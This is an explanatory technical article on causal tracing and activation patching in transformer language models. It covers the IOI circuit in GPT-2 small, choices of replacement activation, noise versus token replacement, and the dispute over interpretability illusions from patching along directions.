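# Causal tracing in language models: what the interventions assume and what the selected components mean

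## How causal tracing works and what it assumes

Causal tracing is a family of experiments for finding which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt, replaces the activity of one internal part with activity recorded on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. Repeating this for every part ranks the parts by their effect on the output, and researchers often present the top-ranked parts as the explanation of the behaviour. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside trained neural networks. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) counts causal tracing among the field's primary tools.

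In its broad sense, "causal tracing" covers any experiment that replaces internal activity and records the change in output. "Patching" means the replacement itself. "Activation patching", "interchange intervention", "resample ablation" and "causal mediation analysis" all name this experiment or close variants of it. "Causal tracing" also has a narrow sense, the procedure that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, in which random noise damages the input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against the name because of this double use.

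### The parts that researchers patch

Nearly all of today's leading language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

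Between input and output, each token position has a running sum of vectors, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its own output to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two kinds of addition. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of (linearly transformed) vectors from there, and adds the result to the current position. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each position by itself. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function, and each number that comes out is the activation of one neuron. Each neuron then adds a fixed vector of its own to the stream, scaled by its activation. With normalisation steps left out, one layer does this to the vector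 $x$ at a given position:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{head}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The vector that yields the prediction is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all heads and MLPs. Each logit is therefore (again leaving normalisation aside) a sum of their separate contributions, which is why we can talk about what one head contributes. But a head can also affect the prediction indirectly. A head in layer 2 may add nothing useful to the logits itself and still matter a great deal, because its output changes where a head in layer 9 attends. We can detect this effect by changing the layer 2 head's output and rerunning the later layers, but not by reading off the terms of the sum.

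A component is any part of the model that an experimenter can intervene on separately. It can be the residual stream at one layer and position, an attention or MLP layer, a head, or a neuron. GPT-2 small, which many experiments on this subject use, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and moving to finer components once the relevant region is clear.

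### The network as a causal graph

A trained network is a fixed series of computations, so we can draw it as a graph from the prompt to the output, with an arrow wherever one quantity is used to compute another. Statisticians call a component between the two a mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard example, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, of a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has an indirect effect through aspirin and a direct effect through everything else. In a language model, the change of prompt corresponds to the drug and the head or neuron under study to the aspirin.

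Experiments are easier on language models than in medicine. An experimenter can run the same model on both prompts as many times as needed, whereas nobody can observe how a patient who took drug A would have fared on drug B. The experimenter also knows the model's computational graph exactly and can set the mediator to any value.

However, every component in the graph has a bypass, which complicates causal tracing. The bypass is all the routes by which information from the input reaches later layers without passing through that component. As Vaidvanathan and colleagues stress, the residual stream guarantees a bypass because it carries the earlier layers' output past whatever the experimenter has patched. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in the same layer.

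### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Suppose someone wants to know whether a certain head H, late in the network, plays a part in this. (H and all numbers in this example are invented.)

The experiment needs a metric, a single number computed from the output that measures the behaviour. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Under softmax, this equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A difference of 4 means "Mary" is about 55 times as probable as "John", zero means they are equally probable, and a negative value means "John" is more probable. The subtraction cancels any effect that raises both logits equally, such as that of a component that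 only detects that some name should come next.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt that shows the behaviour, and the experimenter stores the activation of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes an altered prompt, say "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and the experimenter stores the activations again. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each activation in one run has a counterpart at the same position in the other.
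3. In the patched run, the model processes one of the two prompts once more. When the computation arrives at H, the experimenter overwrites H's output with the stored value from the other run and lets the model carry on. Earlier layers, and the other heads in H's layer, keep their ordinary values. Everything later recomputes from the altered residual stream.

Step 3 can go in either direction. Denoising patches a clean activation into the corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour. Noising patches a corrupted activation into the clean run to see what breaks it.

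| Run | Prompt | Output of head H | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | original | its own | 16.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Corrupted | altered | its own | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Denoising | altered | from the clean run | 10.2 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Noising | original | from the corrupted run | 14.7 | 12.3 | 2.4 |

Denoising H raises the logit difference from 0.0 to 1.0, an effect of 1.0. Noising H lowers it from 4.0 to 2.4, an effect of 1.6. Both measurements are correct, and they use the same head and the same pair of prompts. They differ because the denoising run puts H's clean output into a model that is otherwise processing Anna, Tom and Paul, while in the noising run everything around H still favours "Mary". In causal inference, these are called the pure and the natural indirect effect, and the 0.6 difference between them is the interaction.

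Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show how denoising and noising can give different results. Suppose a behaviour depends on components A and B. If it requires both, denoising A alone restores nothing, because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone destroys the behaviour. If either component suffices, denoising A fully restores the behaviour, and noising A has no effect because B is still intact. As a rule of thumb, denoising finds activations sufficient to restore a behaviour and noising finds activations necessary to maintain it, and neither property implies the other. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, noising is the current default for measuring importance in transformers.

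A component's position in the network also affects the results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron restores the answer completely, even though the head and both word embeddings stay corrupted, because the neuron's clean activation was computed from their clean values. Denoising only the head has no effect. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings. So when denoising a late component is enough to restore a behaviour, earlier components may still have done much of the computation.

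The experimenter repeats the patched run for every component and averages the results over many pairs of prompts. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each head takes 144 patched runs per pair in each direction.

### Where the method came from

Pearl defined direct and indirect effects in 2001. Vig and colleagues first applied them to language models, in a study of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing the noun was to multiply the ratio more than ninetyfold. To find the share that flows through one neuron, the researchers kept the nurse prompt and changed only that neuron's value, setting it to the value it had on the man prompt. They ran this on 2,873 sentences about professions.

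The experiments on attention heads used different sentences, with ambiguous pronouns, and replaced the attention weights rather than the heads' outputs. In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten heads, chosen one at a time for the effect each added, matched the effect of intervening on all 144 at once. Much of the method's appeal probably comes from findings like this, in which a few components account for most of the effect.

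Meng and colleagues studied factual recall. Their main experiment used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. For example, it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They made the corrupted run from the same prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and they repeated the run ten times per prompt with fresh noise. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a drop they report as an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored activations from the clean run one place at a time, which is called denoising.

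Restoring a single residual-stream vector at the last token of the subject, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average. A strong effect just before the prediction was expected, but finding one in the middle layers, well before the end of the prompt, was new. At this early site, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Both figures come from restoring ten consecutive layers together, a detail that is easy to miss because it is in an appendix. Restoring a single MLP or attention layer generally had negligible effects.

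In a further experiment, the researchers froze the MLPs at the subject's last token in their corrupted state while restoring the stream. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring higher layers mostly still worked, which fits the idea that the middle MLPs do something essential in between. Freezing attention instead produced no such pattern. From these results, the researchers concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject as the model processes its last token, and they went on to edit facts by changing the weights of one such layer. Whether tracing shows where to edit is a separate dispute. The traces also had exceptions to the last-token pattern, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was the first word of the name.

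### Indirect object identification

The example about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced the behaviour through GPT-2 small in more detail than anyone had attempted for a natural task. The model is tiny by present standards, but the result remains a standard test case for researchers who propose or criticise tracing methods. In indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. A simple procedure solves the task. It lists the names so far, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, using names that are single tokens. Over more than 100,000 of these sentences, the model's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one by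 3.56 on average, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output with a refinement called path patching. It replaces a head's output only along the direct routes to a chosen destination and holds all other heads at their original values. This separates the head's direct influence from its influence through other heads. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names. The search began with the heads that act on the logits directly, then moved to the heads that alter what those attend to, and so on towards the input. It produced a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections responsible for the behaviour, with 26 heads in seven groups. The table follows the flow of information; "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting from zero.

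| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", the token after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" thanks to the previous-token heads, and signal the same repetition |
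| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, turn the name movers' attention away from the subject, "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over the name movers' work when those are out of action |

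The backup heads were unexpected. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, and a second search, run with the name movers knocked out, found heads that had contributed little before. They acknowledge that the group's boundary is somewhat arbitrary. They kept the eight heads that belonged to no other group and passed a 2% threshold. Only four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers.

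The circuit also consists only of attention heads. The search left the MLPs untouched, although removing the first MLP layer in a side experiment reversed the sign of the logit difference. The 26-head circuit is therefore an account of how information about names moves between positions while the MLPs work normally.

### Five assumptions behind reading an effect as an explanation

In the earlier example, noising the invented head H lowered the logit difference by 1.6. Strictly, the experiment establishes only that replacing H's value with this particular one lowered the logit difference by that amount on these prompts. The claim that H supplies the name is much larger and requires at least the following assumptions.

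1. The patch changes only this component's contribution, so that the measured effect belongs to the component alone. The bypass still carries the other prompt's information, and later layers combine the two. If a later head responds to H only when the bypass delivers a second signal as well, the 1.6 belongs to the combination and not to H.

2. The value put in is one that the model could produce. A replacement activation may be zero, an average, a noised value or a value from another prompt, and not all of these need occur in ordinary operation. Setting to zero a neuron whose activation always lies near 5, for example, may wreck the output simply because later layers have never received such an input.

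3. The rest of the model works as usual during the patch. Only then does the patched run tell us about the component's role in the intact model. With a name mover out of action, a backup head may copy "Mary" in its place, and the name mover looks unimportant.

4. The component is a meaningful unit, with one job that a person could name. Architects chose the division into heads and neurons for computational reasons, and nothing obliges training to respect it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, note that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, so a neuron that looks like a detector of repeated names on IOI prompts could have quite other work to do in a legal contract.

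5. The metric captures the behaviour. A logit difference compares two chosen words and leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. A patch that pushes "John" far down without helping "Mary" raises the score just as a patch that promotes "Mary" would, even if the model's top prediction is now "the".

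## Choosing the activation to put in

The choice of replacement activation determines which information the patch removes and how far the patched run differs from anything the model computes in ordinary use. Both affect which components appear important.

### What the corrupted prompt changes

Patching can only detect information that differs between the two runs. A head that registers that a name should come next has about the same output on every IOI sentence, so swapping its output between two of these sentences changes very little, however much the model depends on it. The table shows four ways to alter "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

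| Alteration | Corrupted prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second "John" becomes "Mary" | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | Which of the two names occurs twice |
| The first two names trade places | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Where the right answer stands |
| Three unrelated names | When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to | None | All the names, and the fact that one repeats |
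| Only the first two names change | When Anna and Tom went to the store, John gave a drink to | None | The names available for copying, and the repetition |

Making "Mary" the repeated name leaves an ordinary IOI sentence with the same two names in the same opening clause. The name movers work as usual in both runs, and the patching effects trace the signal about which name to avoid. Using three unrelated names removes far more, because the prompt no longer contains "Mary" or any repeated name. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a probability of about 0.48 on clean prompts. The probability of that same name falls to 0.03 when it is the repeated one and to 0.0005 with three unrelated names.

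These figures come from Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which also compares the heads found with each alteration. When they corrupted only the second "John", they missed at least two of the three name movers (9.6 and 10.0) with every metric they tried. When they corrupted the first two names instead, nearly every combination of method and metric found all three. A likely reason is that "Mary" no longer occurs in the corrupted prompt. A restored S-inhibition head can still turn attention away from the second name, but the name movers then copy "Anna", and the score of "Mary" does not change. Restoring a name mover's output puts "Mary" back directly. Neither list of heads is wrong, but a study that used only one alteration would miss part of the circuit.

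Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, use the same idea on multiple-choice questions, where a model must choose an option and attach the right letter to it. One of their corrupted prompts swaps the letter of the correct option and another swaps its content, so they can look for the two steps separately. They write that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

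Before patching anything, it helps to write down in one sentence what differs between the two prompts. If the difference is which name occurs twice, the results are about that difference and not about IOI as a whole. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens in turn where the task allows it. The distance between the prompts also affects the interaction between a component and the rest of the model.

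### What each replacement removes and leaves

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's activation can damage the output, whether or not the new value comes from a second prompt. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the damage caused by what the new value inserts. The new value may make later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may be so inconsistent with the other components' activations that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training. Researchers who want to know how much a component contributes need to measure deletion, but the total damage can also include spoofing.

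| Replacement | Value put in | Removes | Leaves | In its favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | The original value plus random noise | A share of the information that depends on the noise level | Traces of the original | Needs no second prompt |
| Zero | 0 | Everything, including any part that never varies | Nothing | Needs no data |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of prompts | Whatever varies within the set | Whatever the set has in common | Keeps the component's constant contribution |
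| Resampled | The component's value on a random prompt from the set | Information about this prompt | Complete but false information about another | The component really produced this value |
| Matched prompt | The component's value on a version of this prompt with a few tokens altered | The altered information | The rest of the prompt | Conflicts least with the other components |
| Optimised constant | One value, fitted to do the least damage | All information about this prompt | Whatever helps on every prompt of the task | Keeps spoofing low |

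Gaussian noise is normally added to the token embeddings, as in Meng and colleagues' study. In denoising, it therefore changes the activations around the restored component, not the value put in. The fixed values are used in noising.

Zeroing has a poor reputation. A head or MLP may write a nearly constant value into the residual stream that later layers have learned to depend on. Zeroing even an irrelevant component can therefore push later, relevant ones outside their normal range, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024). In the paper's experiments, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well with zeros than with means, including some that could be removed when means were used.

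A mean avoids that problem, but it depends on which prompts are averaged. A mean over IOI sentences still carries everything they share, including the fact that a name comes next. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so their mean doesn't carry the fact that a name is repeated. A mean can also be a value that the component never outputs. If a head outputs +1 for half the prompts and −1 for the other half, the mean is 0.

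Resampling puts in a real activation from another prompt, but that activation conflicts with the rest of the model's activations. For example, one head's output comes from a sentence about Anna and Tom while all the others come from a sentence about Mary and John. A matched prompt keeps the conflict small because the two prompts share most tokens. Li and Janson consider this the main reason matched prompts are popular, but they raise two objections. Researchers have to write new matched prompts for every task, and good ones may not exist for some behaviours. The substituted activation also still depends on the original prompt and may contain useful information about it.

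Their own proposal is to look for the constant that does the least harm. For a component $A$, let $M(X)$ be the full model's output on prompt $X$ and $M_A(X, a)$ its output with $A$ fixed at the value $a$. The optimised constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big)\right],$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the two outputs are apart. Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better on average. A resampled value, for instance, is a random draw, so its expected loss is an average over many values of $a$, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Since the constant carries no information about the prompt either, any extra damage from zeros, means or resampling must be spoofing.

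They measured this extra damage for the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on IOI. The table's first row shows how well each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts, in which random distinct names replace the originals. The second row shows the optimised constant's effect as a share of each method's effect, for the median component.

| | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Mean over altered prompts | Matched prompt | Optimised constant |
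|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with matched prompts | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.907 |
| Optimised effect as a share of this effect | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 88.9% | 100% |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the damage done by zeroing came from the inserted zero and not from the missing information. A correlation of 0.59 also means that a list of important components made with zeros would differ considerably from one made with matched prompts.

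The choice of replacement activation also affects how whole circuits are judged. Li and Janson searched for circuits automatically and compared them with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with means, resampled values or values from matched prompts, automatically found circuits with fewer connections had a loss 84–85% lower than the handmade one. With optimised constants, the best circuit of the same size improved on the handmade one by only 29%. They interpret this to mean that spoofing had made the handmade circuit look worse than it was.

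I would still hesitate to treat the optimised constant as the neutral choice.

The fitted constant can fall outside the range of values that the component produces. Because it is fitted to give good performance on the task, it can also supply whatever helps on every prompt. On a narrow task that may be a lot, and the component then looks less important than it is.

In a further experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead of Gaussian noise. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 together recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the most that any five-layer window recovered under noise was 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Li and Janson fitted the constant separately for each component so that restoring that component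 would recover as much as possible, which partly explains the higher peak. The lower values elsewhere are better evidence that the constant gives a sharper result, since the same fitting should have raised them too.

### Noise compared with token replacement

Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian noise with token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in", which has the same number of tokens and its own correct answer. They tested both methods on five tasks, always in the denoising direction, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

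For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. Noise produced the clear peak around layer 16 that Meng and colleagues had based their account of middle-layer MLPs on. With token replacement, the peak hardly stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement. The strength of the evidence for those layers therefore depends on how the prompt is corrupted. The comparison cannot settle whether noise inflates the results, and Zhang and Nanda do not claim that it does.

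On IOI, they corrupted the second mention of the subject in 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. With probability as the metric, token replacement detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, while noise detected two S-inhibition heads and no name movers. Every detected head belonged to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but both methods missed many of the circuit's heads.

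The duplicate-token head 0.10 helps the model on clean prompts, but its measured effect was negative when the embedding was noised, as if it hurt performance. Its usual attention to the first "John" had largely disappeared, probably because it is in the first layer and reads the noised embedding directly.

Zhang and Nanda also measured the name movers' attention. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name an average attention of 0.58. Token replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the two names' roles, whereas noise split the attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The split alone is weak evidence, since a model without information about which name repeats might well attend to both. Stronger evidence is that restoring the S-inhibition heads brought the logit difference back completely under token replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about halfway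 under noise (0.49). The noise had evidently disturbed something besides the signal from those heads. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative.

The other three tasks do not all point the same way:

- In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Token replacement changed the "45" to "01" and found heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, in line with earlier circuit work. Noise gave a scattered picture that shared only a few heads with it, among them 7.10 and 9.1.
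- In the docstring task, a four-layer model without MLPs fills in the name of a function's argument. Noise again produced many extra detections, but heads 3.0 and 3.6 appeared with every corruption and metric.
- In arithmetic with GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peaks for addition and subtraction, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

So noise does not always exaggerate the results, and no simple correction would convert them into the results from token replacement. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever possible, and noise only when no analogous tokens exist or the token counts cannot match.

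### Values that the model would never produce

Token replacement ensures that both prompts are ordinary. The patched run can still be abnormal, because it combines parts of two ordinary runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose that two neurons' activations, plotted as a point in the plane, always fall within distance $r$ of some centre $c$. One prompt gives the point $c + u$ and another gives $c + v$. A patch that takes the first neuron's value from the first prompt and keeps the second neuron's value from the other produces

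$$\hat{h} = c + (u_1, v_2), \qquad \|\hat{h} - c\|^2 = u_1^2 + v_2^2 .$$

The patched point lies outside the ball whenever $u_1^2 + v_2^2 > r^2$. For example, if $r = 1$, $u = (0.8, 0)$ and $v = (0, 0.8)$, both original points are 0.8 from the centre, inside the ball. The patched point is $(0.8, 0.8)$, which is $\sqrt{1.28} \approx 1.13$ from the centre, outside the ball. Each neuron has a value that it often takes, but the two values never occur together.

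In general, for any number of neurons and a set of activations of any shape, every such patch stays inside the set only if each value of each neuron can occur together with every combination of values of the others. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the neurons' axes meet this condition. The neurons of a trained network are usually correlated, and the activations of correlated neurons don't fill a box. The same reasoning applies to a head if we join the outputs of all heads in its layer into one long vector, because the patch then replaces one block of that vector. When the condition fails, the theorem guarantees that some pair of prompts produces a patched activation outside the set, but it doesn't establish how often this happens or whether the output suffers.

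Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence in real networks, for three kinds of intervention:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct;
- replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a small number of learned features, in the same model;
- patching along directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for directions whose patching changes the output as a hypothesis predicts, in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Llama family.

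They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. In all three cases, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. None of the three cases was the ordinary replacement of a head or neuron's value with its value on another prompt, for which the evidence is the theorem.

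### When the divergence matters

Many abnormal values are harmless. If the next weight matrix $W$ maps a deviation $v$ to zero, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, and nothing downstream can depend on $v$. More generally, Grant and colleagues regard a deviation as harmless if adding it to ordinary activations leaves the relevant computation unchanged. For example, if a later layer responds only to the sign of some quantity, a patch can give that quantity an unusual size without affecting the layer's response, as long as the sign is right.

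Harm arises when the abnormal value activates a route that ordinary inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit to show this. It reads four numbers $h_1$ to $h_4$, has three units, and assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{unit 1} &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
\text{unit 2} &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\
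\text{unit 3} &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The patch adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the inputs of class B.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
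| First B input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch moves both B inputs into class A, which seems to confirm that the circuit represents the class with the added direction. The second input changes class through unit 1, which class A also uses, but the first changes class entirely through unit 3, which no ordinary input activates.

The example also shows that the average of inputs from one class may not itself be assigned to that class. The mean of the two class-A inputs is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, for which all three units are zero, so the circuit does not assign it to class A. This weakens one of Grant and colleagues' arguments. They project the patched vector back into the region between the natural class-A inputs, find that the change of class disappears, and conclude that the abnormal part of the vector had caused the change. But the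 projection lands exactly on the mean, so the change would have disappeared whether or not the abnormal part had caused it.

Patching can also cause harm that appears only when the context changes. In an extended version of the circuit, a context signal can push the decision towards a third class, C. A signal of 0.8 moves the patched input into class C, although it is too weak to do this to any unpatched input. Tests with only weaker signals would not have revealed the problem.

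Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A divergence that leaves a layer's final output unchanged doesn't affect a claim about the whole layer, but it may well invalidate a claim about a single neuron inside it.

To reduce the divergence between patched and natural vectors, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training. The penalty grows with the distance between the patched vector and the average of natural vectors that have the intended properties. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes outside the training set.

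The remedy requires a hypothesis about which natural vectors count as equivalent. It also requires something to train, so it can't be applied when the intervention only swaps a head's output between two prompts. The penalty reduces all divergence, whether or not it is harmful, and the smaller deviation that remains can still activate a hidden route. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless.

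### The dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe a specific way in which such a route can produce a convincing false result. Their argument concerns patches along a single direction. For a unit vector $v$, the experimenter changes only the part of an activation that lies along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}}\big)\, v .$$

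This changes the output as intended only if the two prompts differ along $v$ and $v$ influences the output. A direction that the model really uses has both properties. But $v$ can also have both if the prompts differ along one part of it and another, unrelated part influences the output.

A three-neuron network illustrates the steps. For an input $x$, its neurons have the values $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$.

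1. The first neuron varies with the input but has no influence, because its output weight is zero. It is active and inert.
2. The second neuron has the largest output weight but is zero for every input. It is potent and dormant.
3. The third neuron carries the signal.
4. Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two neurons. The neurons change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$.
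5. The output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly what the network outputs for the input 5.

The patch leaves the third neuron unchanged. The first neuron differs between the inputs, and the patch converts that difference into activity in the second. Patching either of these two neurons alone has no effect, because the first does not influence the output and the second is zero in both runs. An experimenter who saw only the output would conclude that the network represents $x$ along $v$.

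Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on IOI. The S-inhibition heads signal whether the repeated name comes first or second. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for this signal in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP. Patching along that direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole MLP layer increased it by 8%. It is suspicious for a direction to have a larger effect than the whole layer containing it. When they removed the direction's inert part, which the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, and patched along the rest, the reduction fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, the same operation lowered the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

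MLPs have many inert directions. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and writes into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so its output matrix maps at least 2,304 independent directions to zero. Makelov and colleagues expect the effect to be common for this reason, and consider patches in the residual stream safer.

Patching whole neurons can mislead in a similar way. Grant and colleagues describe a network with output $h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$, in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal. Patching $h_2$ from $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ into $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ changes the output from 1 to −1, the same as the source's output. This makes $h_2$ look decisive, even though $h_1$ and $h_2$ cancel whenever the network runs without a patch. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

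### The reply and the remaining dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations generally vary along inert directions too, so a direction that describes this variation will usually have an inert part, which reflects the network's geometry rather than an error. Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both papers.

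To show that the test of removing the inert part can fail, they apply it to the third neuron of the toy network, the one that everybody agrees carries the signal. Its direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into an inert part $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ and a remainder $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. They calculate that patching from 5 into 1 along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect survives, so the test rejects a genuine direction.

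That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. The definition of patching along a direction requires rescaling the remainder to length one, which gives an output of exactly 5. Rescaling therefore closes the gap in this example, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that it would make the gap larger. The suspect direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes the rescaled test, because the network has a single output and both remainders point the same way. The toy example still shows that the test can fail to separate good directions from bad ones, though for a different reason from the one given.

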